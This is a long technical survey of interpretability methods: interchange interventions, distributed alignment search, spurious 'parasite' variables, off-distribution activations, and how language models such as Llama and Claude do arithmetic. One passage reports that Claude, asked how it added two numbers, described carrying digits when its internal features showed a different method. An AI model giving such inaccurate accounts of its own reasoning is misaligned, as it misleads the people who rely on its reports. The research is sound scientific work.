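The results for language models were more extreme. The task was indirect object identification, the same kind of sentence completion that GPT-2 did with Mary and John. In one prompt, Juana and Kristi find a mango at a bar, and the text ends with "Kristi gave it to". The correct continuation is "Juana". The proposed program has one variable:

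```
first_repeats = (the name that occurs twice is the one mentioned first)
if first_repeats:  answer with the second name
otherwise:         answer with the first name
```

Sutter and colleagues tested this program on Pythia, a family of language models with published checkpoints from throughout training. They used four sizes, from 31 million to 410 million parameters. Only the two largest ever learned the task, but all four had an IIA of 100% with random weights.

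A model that can't do the task can still get this score because a swap usually creates a combination of coordinates that never arises in an ordinary run. Training the map can therefore make that combination produce the right name, whatever the model would have answered by itself. An IIA higher than the model's accuracy suggests that the map may be doing part of the task. This sometimes happened with rotations too.

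Training did affect how simple the map could be. The largest model began to learn the task at around step 3,000, but an eight-layer reversible network fitted the model almost perfectly at every checkpoint, including the first. Reversible networks with one or two layers reached a perfect score only later in training. A rotation came close to a perfect score only in the fully trained model, and its score roughly followed the model's accuracy. The complexity of the map needed for a good fit was therefore more informative than the best score.

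Sutter and colleagues also ran a test in which they knew the right program. The input contained three pairs of objects. If a, b and c stand for whether each pair matches, the answer was

(a and b) or (b and c)

which is logically the same as

b and (a or c)

One program stores "a and b" and "b and c", while the other stores b and "a or c". The researchers trained one network to follow the first program under swaps and another to follow the second, then tested both programs on each network. With a rotation as the map, the program that a network was trained to follow scored about 100% at the layer where the researchers had put its variables. The other program scored about 75% in one network and 65% in the other. With a reversible network as the map, these differences almost vanished. The test favours rotations because training had assigned each variable to its own neurons, an arrangement that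 a rotation can recover.

### Maps that miss variables and maps that find any

A trained network may store a variable in a way that no rotation can isolate. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) describes small recurrent networks that learned to repeat a sequence, storing each symbol as the direction of a vector and its position in the sequence as the vector's length. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that the symbol k has the direction u, and that the network multiplies u by 1 for first place and by 0.1 for second place. It then stores "kk" as 1.1u. Both copies of k lie along the same line, so no rotation can give them separate coordinates. A researcher who tried only rotations might conclude that the network had no variable for the second symbol.

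A reversible network might find that variable, but it might also find one that the network being studied doesn't have. Sutter and colleagues call this the non-linear representation dilemma. They recommend linear maps, such as rotations, if there is reason to think the studied network stores the variable linearly. Otherwise, researchers have to weigh how complex a map is against how well it fits, and there is no agreed way to do that. The same problem came up with probes, since a powerful probe can learn to compute a quantity instead of reading it from the network. Researchers proposed measuring a probe's complexity or its capacity to memorize, but never agreed on a solution.

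Geiger and colleagues knew of no variable in a large pretrained language model that was stored non-linearly. This is weak support for using linear maps by default, because most searches have used linear maps, which would probably miss non-linearly stored variables even if they were common.

### Maps that fail on new names

The theorem also doesn't guarantee that a map learned from limited data will work on new inputs. The lookup table above, for example, covers whole numbers up to 10, so it has no entry for (11, 4). Sutter and colleagues describe their construction as an extreme form of overfitting.

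Training can fail to find a map even when the theorem suggests that one exists. One example is another program for hierarchical equality, which stores only the identity of the first object. Its IIA stayed near 50% with every kind of map. A reversible network trained to learn the map scored over 99% on its training data when it had 1,000 examples, but no more than 55% when it had 1.28 million. The researchers think it lacked the capacity for such a complicated map.

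The perfect scores on Juana and Kristi's task were for sentences outside the map's training data, so the map hadn't just memorized whole sentences. But the training data did include the names in those sentences. When Sutter and colleagues used different names for training and testing, they could no longer find a map for the untrained model with 410 million parameters. For the trained version of the same model, a reversible network still scored 100% and a rotation did reasonably well. This is a good reason to be cautious about the perfect scores for random models. Researchers who claim to have found a variable should test the map on names, objects or numbers that were not used to fit it.

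Testing on new objects isn't always enough. The inputs for hierarchical equality were random vectors, so the test objects were nearly always new, and untrained networks still scored above 80%. An untrained network probably preserves its inputs well enough for the map to learn the comparison itself. Running the same search on an untrained network would reveal this problem. If it scores almost as well as the trained network, the trained network's score is weak evidence of anything it learned.

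### Whether a rock runs every program

Philosophers had a similar argument decades earlier about what it takes for a physical object to carry out a computation. In 1988, Hilary Putnam argued that if some mapping from physical states to computational states is enough, then almost any object carries out almost every computation.

Suppose a traffic light goes from red to green to amber and back to red. A rock warming in the sun is in a slightly different physical state every minute. If we label its states in the first and fourth minutes "red", the second "green" and the third "amber", the rock goes through the traffic light's states in the right order. The match comes entirely from the labels, just as the match with program A came from the lookup table. John Searle made a similar argument in 1992.

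David Chalmers replied in a 1996 paper, "Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?" He required the computation's state to have several components, each corresponding to a separate part of the physical system. The causal relations among those parts must also match the computation's rules, including for states that the system never enters. Our labels for the rock don't meet this requirement, because they don't specify what would have happened if the light had been amber in the first minute.

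Geiger and colleagues point out that the theorem is an even stronger triviality argument. Interchange interventions test the kind of counterfactual that Chalmers asked for, and they test each variable separately, but an unrestricted map still passes. Unlike the argument about the rock, the theorem assumes that the network already gives the right answers, so it applies only to programs for a task that the network can do.

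They solve this by defining implementation relative to a set of admissible maps. A network may implement a program if all invertible maps are allowed, but not if only rotations are. Geiger and colleagues count even the first case as implementation. Someone with the map could set each of the program's variables in the network and get exactly the predicted result, and in their view that is most of what a causal explanation offers.

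They say that some true claims of this kind explain little. We usually want to know what a network will do with new inputs or after more training, not only how it behaves on one fixed list of inputs. Suppose a child is shown two shapes and two faces, and can tell whether both pairs match or neither does. If the child does this by judging each pair "same" or "different" and comparing the results, we would expect the child to manage with arrows too. We would have no reason to expect this from a lookup table fitted to shapes and faces.

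On this view, the best maps are those that fit how a system handles new inputs, and they may differ between systems and tasks. Linear maps are a plausible choice because later layers can easily use information that is stored linearly. Geiger and colleagues also cite some evidence for them, from work in which variables located with linear maps helped predict how a model would cope with altered questions, such as ones with prices in Canadian dollars or Turkish lira.

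They also argue that the maps in the theorem are very hard to find, and that even reversible networks failed to learn them. This holds for the program that stores the first object's identity, but not for the program with both equality variables or the one for Juana and Kristi. The difficulty of learning a map therefore doesn't reliably rule out false ones.

### More than 45,000 explanations of one network

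Researchers can find too many explanations even without a complicated map. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network to compute whether two bits differ. The network had two hidden layers of three neurons each, small enough for them to check every possible circuit.

Eighty-five circuits did the task perfectly when everything else was removed. To read a neuron in a circuit as a logic gate, we split its activations into a range that means 0 and a range that means 1, and there is often more than one way to do this. Suppose a neuron adds the two input bits, so that its value is 0, 1, 1 and 2 on the inputs 00, 01, 10 and 11. It computes OR if we put the dividing line between 0 and 1, but AND if we put it between 1 and 2. The circuits had an average of 535.8 consistent interpretations each, or 45,543 in total.

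Méloux and colleagues also started from a program and looked for it in the network. There are 56 different formulas for the task with up to three levels of "and", "or" and "not". They tested two and found each in more than one place with an IIA of 100%. Together, the two had 159 perfect matches with no unnecessary parts.

The researchers repeated the experiment with hidden layers of two to five neurons. The table shows the median number of explanations they found in the smallest and largest networks, excluding networks in which they found none.

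| Search | Two neurons per layer | Five neurons per layer |
|---|---|---|
| Start from circuits | 38 | 910,000 |
| Start from programs | 8 | 3,700 |

No network had exactly one interpretation in the search from circuits, and fewer than 2% had exactly one match in the search from programs. Training a network to compute several logic gates at once reduced the number of explanations, but only up to about four gates.

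Méloux and colleagues count the same program in different neurons as separate explanations. This is reasonable if we want to know where a computation happens, but it inflates the number of different algorithms. The 45,543 interpretations had to agree only with the activations the circuit produces in ordinary runs, while the 159 matches had to hold under interchange interventions.

The task also makes wrong explanations hard to detect because, apart from a little random noise, it has only four inputs and therefore sixteen base–source pairs. A task with more varied inputs would give a false program more chances to fail. A larger network alone didn't solve the problem. In one that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers contained 3,209 circuits that gave the same outputs as the originals.

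Choosing the simplest explanation did not narrow the candidates to one in these experiments either. Méloux and colleagues also doubt that an explanation should be rejected in favor of an entirely different one just because it has one more node.

### Whether there has to be one right program

Having several correct explanations may not be a problem if each of them lets us predict and control the network. Méloux and colleagues take this view seriously and compare it to classical mechanics. The Lagrangian and Hamiltonian versions use different basic quantities but make the same predictions, and physicists use whichever is more convenient. Someone who only wants to change a network's answer could likewise use whichever of two matching programs is more convenient.

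This works only as long as the programs agree in the situations we care about. The forum post *Small foundational puzzle for causal theories of mechanistic interpretability* gives a simple case where they don't. A model has two inputs that are always equal, and only one of them affects the output. A program that uses the other input still counts as a valid causal abstraction. If the two inputs ever differ, this program makes wrong predictions, and anyone who tries to control the model by changing only the input the program uses will have no effect. Causal scrubbing has the same weakness with features that always occur together.

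A commenter suggested adding an explicit condition to the program that the inputs are equal. The post's author agreed that this would make its predictions correct, but objected that the program would still give the wrong cause. With the condition, users at least know where the program stops being reliable, but for a language model, researchers often wouldn't know which conditions to list.

Knowing whether two explanations really differ would also help. Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, treat two programs as equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other. Nobody can check every network, so they approximate this by making variants of each of two models, changing only components that don't matter to the task, and comparing the activations of the models and their variants. If a model's own variants resemble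 it no more than the other model does, the two models probably share a program. The score is 1 if the comparison can't distinguish the models and 0 if it always can.

The method was tested on transformers that check whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. Four of the programs sorted the list and two counted, and each program had 100 transformers. Pairs of networks that ran the same program had high scores. The average score was 0.43 between networks running different sorting programs and 0.01 between a sorting network and a counting one, so the scores also reflected how closely two programs were related.

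Sun and Toneva then applied the method to indirect object identification in trained models. Earlier studies had found that GPT-2 models of two sizes use one circuit for this task, while Pythia models use another. Scores averaged 0.73 and 0.92 within the two families and 0.13 between them. If a small model and a large model do share a program, researchers could study the small one and apply what they learn to the large one.

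The method requires knowledge of which components can safely be changed, and it doesn't identify the shared program. It also measures similarity by how well a linear function can turn one model's activations into the other's, so it may miss a program that two models store in different non-linear ways. Sun and Toneva acknowledge that equivalence depends on the maps and the level of detail that researchers choose. If every map is allowed and the program specifies only the final answer, all networks that do the task implement it, and we learn nothing about how two of them work by calling them equivalent.

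## Variables found by the search but not used by the model

An unrestricted map can make almost any program fit a network that gets the right answers, so there is good reason to allow only rotations or other linear maps. But linear maps can also produce false matches. A direction can be mistaken for a variable if the value along it differs between inputs and copying that value from one input's run to another's changes the output. A linear map can create such a direction by combining two unrelated directions.

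### A direction that works only under intervention

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, illustrate the problem with a network that passes a number x through three hidden neurons:

```
h1 = x
h2 = 0
h3 = x
output = 2·h2 + h3
```

The number reaches the output through h3. Neuron h1 also holds x, but it is disconnected, meaning nothing later depends on it. Neuron h2 is dormant because it is 0 on every input, although changing it would change the output.

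Suppose the base input is 1 and the source input is 5. Copying only h1 or only h2 doesn't change the output. But we can also rotate the activations and copy the direction halfway between h1 and h2, which amounts to copying their sum. To raise the sum from 1 to 5, the swap adds 2 to both h1 and h2. The hidden activations go from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1), and the output becomes 2 × 2 + 1 = 5, the same as if we had copied h3. This works because h1 differs between the two inputs and h2 affects the output.

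MLPs can contain many such combinations. In GPT-2, an MLP's 3,072 neurons write to only 768 dimensions of the residual stream, so at least 2,304 dimensions are disconnected. Makelov and colleagues argue that a false direction probably exists in any MLP that lies between two components communicating through the residual stream, even if the MLP plays no part in the task.

The researchers tested this on the sentences about Mary and John. The heads that suppress the repeated name, in layers 7 and 8, signal whether that name came first or second, and the name-copying heads use this signal. The researchers used DAS to look for the signal in the residual stream after layer 8, which has to carry it, and in the MLP of layer 8, which seemed to contribute little. In the table, "preference removed" is how much of the model's preference for the right name disappears, on average. A value above 100% means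 the model prefers the wrong name on average.

| What the swap copies | Preference removed | Answers changed |
|---|---|---|
| MLP: learned direction | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| MLP: learned direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| MLP: all activations | −8% | 0% |
| Residual stream: learned direction | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| Residual stream: learned direction without its disconnected part | 127.5% | 63.1% |
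| Residual stream: all activations | 123.6% | 54.8% |

(In the residual stream, "disconnected" means that the three main name-copying heads don't respond to it.)

The MLP direction loses most of its effect without its disconnected part. Copying the whole MLP has no such effect, even though this also copies the learned direction. The researchers ran these tests on new names, places and sentence templates, so testing on new inputs isn't enough to expose the problem. They even found a direction with a stronger effect after replacing the MLP's weights with random numbers.

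### Whether it is an illusion

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) object in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* that the removal test can reject a direction that the network uses. In the three-neuron example, the direction of h3 is (0, 0, 1). Part of it, (0, −0.4, 0.8), is disconnected, because 2 × (−0.4) + 0.8 = 0. The rest is (0, 0.4, 0.2), and when they copied along it from 5 into 1, the output rose only to 1.8.

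However, this result depends on leaving the remainder at its reduced length. The original test rescales it to length one, which makes the output 5, the full effect. According to the reply, rescaling should make the loss larger, but the arithmetic gives no loss. The false direction also gives 5 after rescaling, because every direction leaves the same remainder in a network with one output number. The test therefore can't distinguish true from false directions in this small network, though it can in an MLP with 768 outputs.

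The broader objection still holds because training doesn't prevent a useful signal from having a disconnected part, so a weaker effect after removing that part doesn't prove that a direction is false. Wu and colleagues also point out that one can describe the small network as computing x − x + x, with two signals that normally cancel. Makelov and colleagues accept that real MLPs could contain such signals, but think it unlikely that so many would cancel almost exactly. Their result with random weights supports this view, since training can't have put a cancelling signal there.

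The two groups also disagree about how to interpret the measurements. Wu and colleagues take 4.2% as a failure to find anything. They note that a preference can halve without changing the answer, as when a probability falls from 0.505 to 0.5025. The original paper had already argued that several components often share a signal, and that three shifts of this size would together change the answer.

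In another experiment, a swap made GPT-2 XL complete "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Rome". But the researchers had fitted a separate direction to each pair of facts and tested it on the same pair. Wu and colleagues object that this result shows only that one can copy an answer. So neither experiment produced a false variable with a high IIA on new inputs.

### How gender can seem to control a verb

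*Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) did find such variables. It begins with a thought experiment about a language model that makes verbs agree with their subjects in number. The experiment adds a neuron that records the subject's gender but has no outgoing connections, so it doesn't change the model's behavior. Yet a map can join this neuron to the direction that controls the verb, so that gender seems to determine whether the verb is plural.

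For example, suppose a model has two activations. The first is −2 for a man and 2 for a woman, and the second is −1 for a singular subject and 1 for a plural one. The model writes "are" if the second activation is positive and "is" otherwise, so it doesn't use the first. "The man next to the counter" gives (−2, −1), "the woman next to the counter" gives (2, −1), and the model writes "is" after both.

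A false program could write "is" after a man and "are" after a woman. We rotate the two activations by 45 degrees and let their sum stand for the program's gender variable. The sum is −3 for the man and 1 for the woman. Copying the woman's sum into the sentence about the man adds 2 to each activation, as in the previous example, and gives (0, 1).

| What we copy from "woman" into "man" | New activations | Verb |
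|---|---|---|
| First activation (gender) | (2, −1) | is |
| Second activation (number) | (−2, −1) | is |
| Their sum | (0, 1) | are |
| Both activations | (2, −1) | is |

Changing the subject's gender seems to have made the verb plural, although both subjects are singular. The reverse swap gives (0, −3) and "is", which the false program also predicts.

Sutter and colleagues call the gender direction discriminative because its value is above some threshold for all inputs with a feature and below minus that threshold for all others. The number direction is a steering direction because the model gives one kind of output when its value is above a threshold and the other kind when it is below minus that threshold. A parasite feature is a false variable that combines a discriminative direction with a steering direction that has an independent role in the model.

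Makelov's dormant neuron was 0 on every input, but this steering direction is active in ordinary sentences. The discriminative direction might not be disconnected either, since the model may use gender to choose between "he" and "she". The two directions also represent different concepts, whereas h1 and h3 both held x, so it is harder to defend the result as just another description of the network. The small network's output depends on x, but the verb doesn't depend on gender.

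A rotation can produce this effect only if the inputs are far enough apart. If the gender values were −0.5 and 0.5, the same swap would give (0, −0.5), and the verb would stay singular. Linear maps that stretch the activations can produce the effect even with these values. Suppose the map's two coordinates are gender and (number − 2 × gender). Copying the first raises gender by 1, so number has to rise by 2 to keep the second fixed. The result is (0.5, 1), and the verb becomes "are".

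Suppose, more generally, that a swap changes the steering value by λ for each unit of difference in the discriminative value. When the two directions are perpendicular, the proof needs a λ for which

(m + s) / 2d < λ < g / w

Here d and s are the discriminative and steering thresholds, m is the largest absolute steering value of any input, g is the smallest distance between an input's steering value and a threshold, and w is the widest spread of discriminative values within a class. The left side makes swaps between classes strong enough to change the output, and the right side keeps swaps within a class from changing it. Rotations can also pass, but under stricter conditions.

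The proof also requires the program to predict the model's ordinary answers, a condition the paper doesn't list. If we copy a sentence about a woman into itself, the model still outputs "is", but the false program outputs "are".

### False variables in real models

The experiments compared rotations with slightly more flexible maps, which also stretch two of the rotated coordinates. Each swap copied only one coordinate.

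For the gender program, Sutter and colleagues fitted maps to 400 pairs of sentences and tested them on 50 others. In Pythia-1B, the flexible map had a strong effect and the rotation a weaker one. In Qwen2-1.5B, the best flexible map multiplied the odds of the falsely predicted verb by about 17, and the best rotation by about 8. In GPT-2 Medium, both multiplied them by about 12, so restricting the search to rotations did not reduce the effect in that model. By comparison, real agreement in number multiplied the odds by about 74.

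Another false program made sentiment depend on a review's topic, labeling entertainment positive and food negative. The researchers tested it on Llama-3.1-8B with sentences such as "The concert was impressive and rewarding". Copying the false variable from a sentence about breakfast made "negative" more likely, even though both sentences were positive. Swaps between the two topics multiplied the odds of the program's predicted label by about 37, on nouns and adjectives that the researchers hadn't used to fit the map.

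The carried 1 in two-digit addition is a more realistic example than either program, and the MIB benchmark includes it as a plausible variable. The ones digits produce a carry in 27 + 64 = 91 but not in 18 + 11 = 29. Copying "no carry" from the second sum into the first should change 91 to 81. Rotations had failed to find this variable reliably in Llama-3.1-8B, which gets over 99% of such sums right. Trained on 34,400 pairs, the flexible map found a direction that changed the answers as predicted much more consistently.

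Sutter and colleagues then fitted the same kind of map to programs in which a carry changes the answer by a number from 1 to 9 instead of 10. If the number is 3, for example, the swap should change 91 to 88. For each of the nine numbers, swaps gave the predicted answer at least 96.6% of the time. No correct method of addition has a carry worth 3, so the success with 10 is weak evidence that Llama has a carry variable.

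Removing the two-dimensional plane that contained the supposed carry lowered accuracy only from 99.1% to 98.8%. After removing random planes, accuracy averaged 99.12%. This is strong evidence that the model does not use this variable, but not proof, because other parts of the model might have compensated.

In their most specific test for parasites, the researchers chose points throughout the plane, moved a random input to each one and recorded the output. For the false gender variable and the supposed carry, the inputs separated along one diagonal, while the output changed along the other. The last row of the gender table shows the same pattern on a small scale, because moving the man all the way to the woman's position leaves the verb singular. For real agreement in number, by contrast, each class of input already lay in the region that produced its own output.

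These results don't rule out that Llama stores a carry variable in some other way, perhaps non-linearly. The next section covers how models add.

### Activations outside the normal range

Swaps can also mislead by giving a network activations it never produces. Grant and colleagues show in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* that this is hard to avoid. Suppose a network's activations fill a disc of radius 1. If we take the first coordinate from (1, 0) and the second from (0, 1), we get (1, 1), which is outside the disc because it is 1.41 from the centre. They prove that among convex shapes, only boxes aligned with the coordinate axes avoid this problem.

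Grant and colleagues also measured how far interventions move activations from ordinary ones in language models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. They tried DAS, adding the average difference between two groups of activations, and replacing activations with a sparse autoencoder's reconstruction. All three produced activations that differed from ordinary ones by more than the normal variation. Grant and colleagues don't conclude that earlier results from these methods are wrong, because unusual activations can be harmless. If later layers use only the sign of a number, replacing 3 with 1 changes nothing, even if 1 is an unusual value there. Changes in disconnected directions also have no effect.

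A network with three ReLU neurons shows how such activations can mislead. It assigns an input to class A if any neuron is above zero, and otherwise to class B:

```
n1 = ReLU(0.75a + 0.25b + 0.5d − 0.5)
n2 = ReLU(b − 0.5)
n3 = ReLU(a + b − c − d)
```

Class A contains (1, 0, 1, 0), which activates n1, and (0, 1, 1, 0), which activates n2. Class B contains (0, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1, 1), which activate nothing. The average of class A minus the average of class B is (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5). Adding this difference to (0, 0, 1, 0) gives (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5), and the network now answers A, as a researcher would hope. But only n3 is active, and n3 is never active on a real input from either class, so the researcher has changed the answer through a route that the network doesn't normally use.

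The side effects may also appear only in some contexts. Grant and colleagues added a class C, which the network normally chooses only if a separate context value is above 1.25. After the intervention, a value above 0.75 was enough. Tests with lower values would have missed the change.

Their proposed correction adds a penalty to DAS. For each swap, they find real inputs on which the program's variables have the values that the swap should produce. They average the network's activations on those inputs and compare this average with the activations after the swap:

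total loss = DAS loss + ε × ½ × (squared distance − cosine similarity)

In a 7-billion-parameter model, a small ε brought the activations closer to their normal range without lowering IIA. On artificial data, applying the penalty only to the proposed variables reduced measured divergence from 0.032 to 0.007, and IIA stayed above 99%. Those maps also worked better on classes left out of training. But the penalty applies equally to harmless and misleading changes, and it doesn't guarantee that a swap uses the normal route.

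In the gender example, the penalty would compare the activation (0, 1) with (2, −1), the average for sentences about a woman, and count the difference against the map. Comparing activations only with the model's overall range would be less effective against parasites, because (0, 1) might be an ordinary activation for "the teachers".

*reward-lens* (2026) describes a software library that checks whether activations fall within the overall range. It flags unusual activations by their Mahalanobis distance, which measures distance from the average relative to normal variation, and treats them as misleading if changing them has a large effect. But a successful intervention on a real variable should also have a large effect. The default distance limit of 2 is strict too, because ordinary activations in a 100-dimensional space typically have a distance of about 10.

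*How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports that interventions at two neighbouring tokens in Gemma 3 moved activations similarly far from their usual values but had very different effects on the confidence the model expressed. General disruption therefore can't explain the difference, although a parasite feature still could.

### Checks beyond a high IIA

The easiest check is to compare the program's answers with the model's ordinary answers, which rules out the gender program. When an average IIA hides such failures, the sorting method of Li and colleagues would reveal them, because swaps between two sentences about women don't match the program. Comparing ordinary answers doesn't help with the carried 1, because Llama adds correctly. New words are also worth testing, but the false sentiment variable passed that test.

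A more demanding control is to search for a program that nobody believes the model runs. This search should use the same model, the same kind of map and a similar amount of data. If it succeeds, as it did for a program with a carry worth 3, then success with the intended program is little evidence that the model runs it. An untrained network can't replace this control, because the search may find a variable that the model doesn't use by combining two directions that the model learned in training.

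The best evidence that a model uses a variable is that later layers use the activations that carry it. The direction that Makelov and colleagues found in the residual stream had a cosine similarity of 0.78 with the direction the name-copying heads were most sensitive to, compared with about 0.03 for random directions. The earlier heads that compute the position also wrote to this direction. In the gender example, the corresponding directions would be perpendicular. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) argues that even recovering a feature uniquely doesn't establish that the model computes with it.

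Makelov and colleagues recommended searching in the residual stream because all information at a token must pass through it. This is still sensible, but Sutter and colleagues found their false variables there. Researchers should therefore also copy a larger set of activations around the proposed variable, and test what happens when they remove the variable. If the larger copy has no effect, or removing the variable doesn't harm the model's performance, it is doubtful that the model uses the variable. Neither result is decisive, because signals in the larger copy can cancel each other out, and a model can have backup mechanisms that compensate for the removal.

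To learn how reliable such checks are, researchers need cases where they already know the answer, such as the compiled networks with a duplicate variable. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) uses cases with known answers to score methods meant to detect misleading interventions.

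## Arithmetic in language models, where no single short program fits

Llama-3.1-8B gets nearly every two-digit sum right, so a short program for addition describes its behaviour well. Most people learn column addition at school. For 36 + 59, it goes:

```
ones   = 6 + 9 = 15
digit  = 5;  carry = 1
tens   = 3 + 5 + carry = 9
answer 95
```

The carry variable proposed for this model was almost certainly spurious, which is evidence against the model using column addition. But the standard accepts any readable program that passes its tests, not only the textbook method. Llama also needs a carry less than a child adding by hand does, because its vocabulary has a single token for every whole number below 1,000, so it can produce 95 in one step instead of writing the 5 and then the 9.

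### An estimate and a last digit

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, traced 36 + 59 through Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model that Anthropic released in October 2024. They trained a cross-layer transcoder with 30 million features to stand in for the model's MLPs, then drew a graph of the features that influenced the answer. On one route, a feature for adding something near 36 to something near 60 led to a feature for a sum near 92. On a parallel route, a feature for adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9 led to a feature for a sum ending in 5. Together they give 95. Simplified into a program, this is:

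```
estimate = rough sum of 36 and 59       (about 92)
last     = last digit of 6 + 9          (5)
answer   = the number nearest to estimate that ends in last
```

This program has no carry. The estimate can be wrong by up to 4 without affecting the answer.

Column addition also returns 95, but the two programs give different answers if we overwrite the last digit with 8. Column addition keeps the 9 in the tens place and answers 98. The two-route program answers 88, because 88 is closer to 92 than 98 is.

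A published intervention comes close to this test but doesn't distinguish between the two programs. In an academic citation, the model had to work out a journal's year of publication, in effect by adding the volume number, 36, to 1959, and the same "6 + 9" feature was active. When Lindsey and colleagues replaced it with a "9 + 9" feature, the prediction changed from 1995 to 1998. Column addition predicts this change, but so does the two-route program if its estimate was above 1993. The result is better evidence that the model reuses one feature for additions in very different texts.

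When the researchers asked Claude how it had got 95, it wrote that it had added the ones, carried the 1 and added the tens. The graph for that conversation contained the same features as before, so Claude had described the school method instead of the one it had used.

Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying insight from such graphs for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The graphs also describe the transcoder, which can leave out intermediate steps that the real model takes.

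### Thousands of small rules

In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (2024), Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues studied individual neurons in Llama3-8B, Llama3-70B, Pythia-6.9B and GPT-J. They first found a circuit for arithmetic in Llama3-8B by copying activations between prompts. The circuit scored 0.96 on a scale where 0 is the score with every component ablated and 1 is the full model's score. About 200 neurons per layer (1.5%) in the circuit's middle and late MLPs were enough for each operation.

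Many of these neurons respond to simple patterns. One is active for subtractions with a result between 150 and 180, and it raises the scores of answers in that range. Others respond when the first number is even, or when the result leaves a particular remainder after division by some number. The researchers call this collection a "bag of heuristics".

A made-up example shows how such rules can together produce an exact answer. Suppose three rules are active for 36 + 59, and each gives one point to every answer that fits it.

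| Candidate answer | Between 90 and 99 | Odd | Ends in 5 | Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| 93 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| 85 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 94 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

None of the rules determines the answer, but 95 gets the most points.

For each operation, Nikankin and colleagues matched 91% of the top 3,200 neurons to at least one type of rule. A match required an overlap of only 0.6 between the prompts that activated the neuron and the prompts the rule covers. Removing all the neurons for one type of rule lowered accuracy on the prompts that rule covers by an average of 29 points, from about 95%. Accuracy fell less on prompts the rule doesn't cover.

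These results show that the neurons matter, and roughly when, but not that the written rules could replace them. The score of 0.96 is for a circuit that still has its real neurons. The rules alone would also predict the model's mistakes poorly. Prompts the model got wrong had more matching neurons, on average, than prompts it got right, but the matching neurons on the wrong prompts gave the right answer slightly less total support. A program made from these rules would therefore have to include how strongly each rule applies.

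### Adding by rotation

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, began with how models represent numbers. They studied the 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99, of which GPT-J got 80.5% right, Pythia-6.9B 77.2% and Llama-3.1-8B 98.0%. Nine quantities describe much of what the models store about a number a. One is a itself, and the others are

cos(2πa/T) and sin(2πa/T), for T = 2, 5, 10 and 100

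Each pair gives a position on a circle, like the hand of a clock that goes round once every T numbers. On the circle with T = 10, 36 is in the same place as 6. To add two numbers, one can add their angles:

| T | Angle for 36 | Angle for 59 | Total | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0° | 180° | 180° | odd |
| 5 | 72° | 288° | 360°, or 0° | multiple of 5 |
| 10 | 216° | 324° | 540°, or 180° | ends in 5 |
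| 100 | 129.6° | 212.4° | 342° | 95 |

The last circle would be enough if the angles were exact. But neighbouring numbers are only 3.6° apart on it, compared with 36° on the circle for last digits, so the smaller circles can correct small errors.

To test this in GPT-J, Kantamneni and Tegmark replaced the activations for the first number with values from their formula. This raised the right answer's score by 7.21 units, compared with 8.34 for the real activations and 3.09 for a polynomial with the same number of terms. They also found that the model could complete 80% of the prompts using 1% of its neurons, with the rest held at their averages. When they replaced the inputs to that 1% with fitted waves, the model kept roughly 75% of the performance it had with the real inputs. Replacing real values with formulas tests an explanation more directly than ablation does, because the model has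 to compute its answer from the values the formulas supply.

But the program lacks its central step. The researchers found MLPs that read the two numbers and produce the position of the sum, but couldn't isolate how they do it. They suspect an identity such as

cos(a + b) = cos(a)cos(b) − sin(a)sin(b)

and note that rotation might be only one of several methods the models use. The sum's position also had less causal effect in Llama than in the other two models.

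The rotation and bag-of-heuristics accounts overlap. A neuron that responds to sums ending in 5 implements a rule and also picks out one position on the circle of last digits. Nikankin and colleagues argue that such periodic features are only part of the mechanism, since other neurons, such as those that respond to a range of results, don't fit a circle as naturally.

### Six months after August

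A program can fit the overall steps of a calculation even if nobody can write a short program for one of those steps. Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, found such a case in Llama-3.1-8B, with questions like "what month is six months after August?" The model seems to run:

```
n      = number of the month + months to add     (8 + 6 = 14)
answer = the month that n stands for             (February)
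```

DAS found the month and the number of months to add just before the MLP in layer 18, with an IIA above 95%. After that MLP, the IIA for the month fell by about 80 points and the result became available. Feucht and colleagues then copied the activations for the sum from "6 + 8 =" into questions about months, which made the model answer "February" about as reliably as it normally answers such questions. Copying in the opposite direction, from the August question into an ordinary sum, made the model answer 14, or sometimes 114. More than 60% of such swaps gave the expected number or that number plus 100, and none gave a month.

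The program also helps locate mistakes. For 63% of the questions the model got wrong, the same kind of swap revealed the correct sum, such as 30 for the month twenty months after October. In those cases, the model had added correctly but failed to turn the sum into a month.

The researchers identified 28 neurons involved in the addition step, about 0.2% of those in the layer's MLP, and sorted them by period (2, 5, 10, 20, 50 or 100). Ablating them reduced accuracy on ordinary sums from 95% to 24%. Ablating all the other neurons in that MLP left accuracy at 86%. These results support the earlier work on rotation. The list is far shorter than 3,200 neurons, though it covers only one layer.

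The researchers could also change the model's answer by moving the sum's position on the circles, but only after making the circles ten times their natural size. They call their explanation "compelling, but incomplete" in *A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network*, a plain-language account from Goodfire, the interpretability company where several of them work.

### Carries in longer sums

A model that writes a long answer digit by digit from left to right must account for carries from columns it hasn't written yet. *Modular Arithmetic* (2025) describes separate groups of neurons for each digit and tests whether they also handle carries. The test copied the activations of the tens-digit neurons from 347 + 482 = 829, where the tens column produces a carry, into 347 + 231 = 578. The answer should change from 578 to 628 if those neurons also send the carry, and to 528 if they handle only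 their own digit. The results suggest that separate mechanisms handle the carry.

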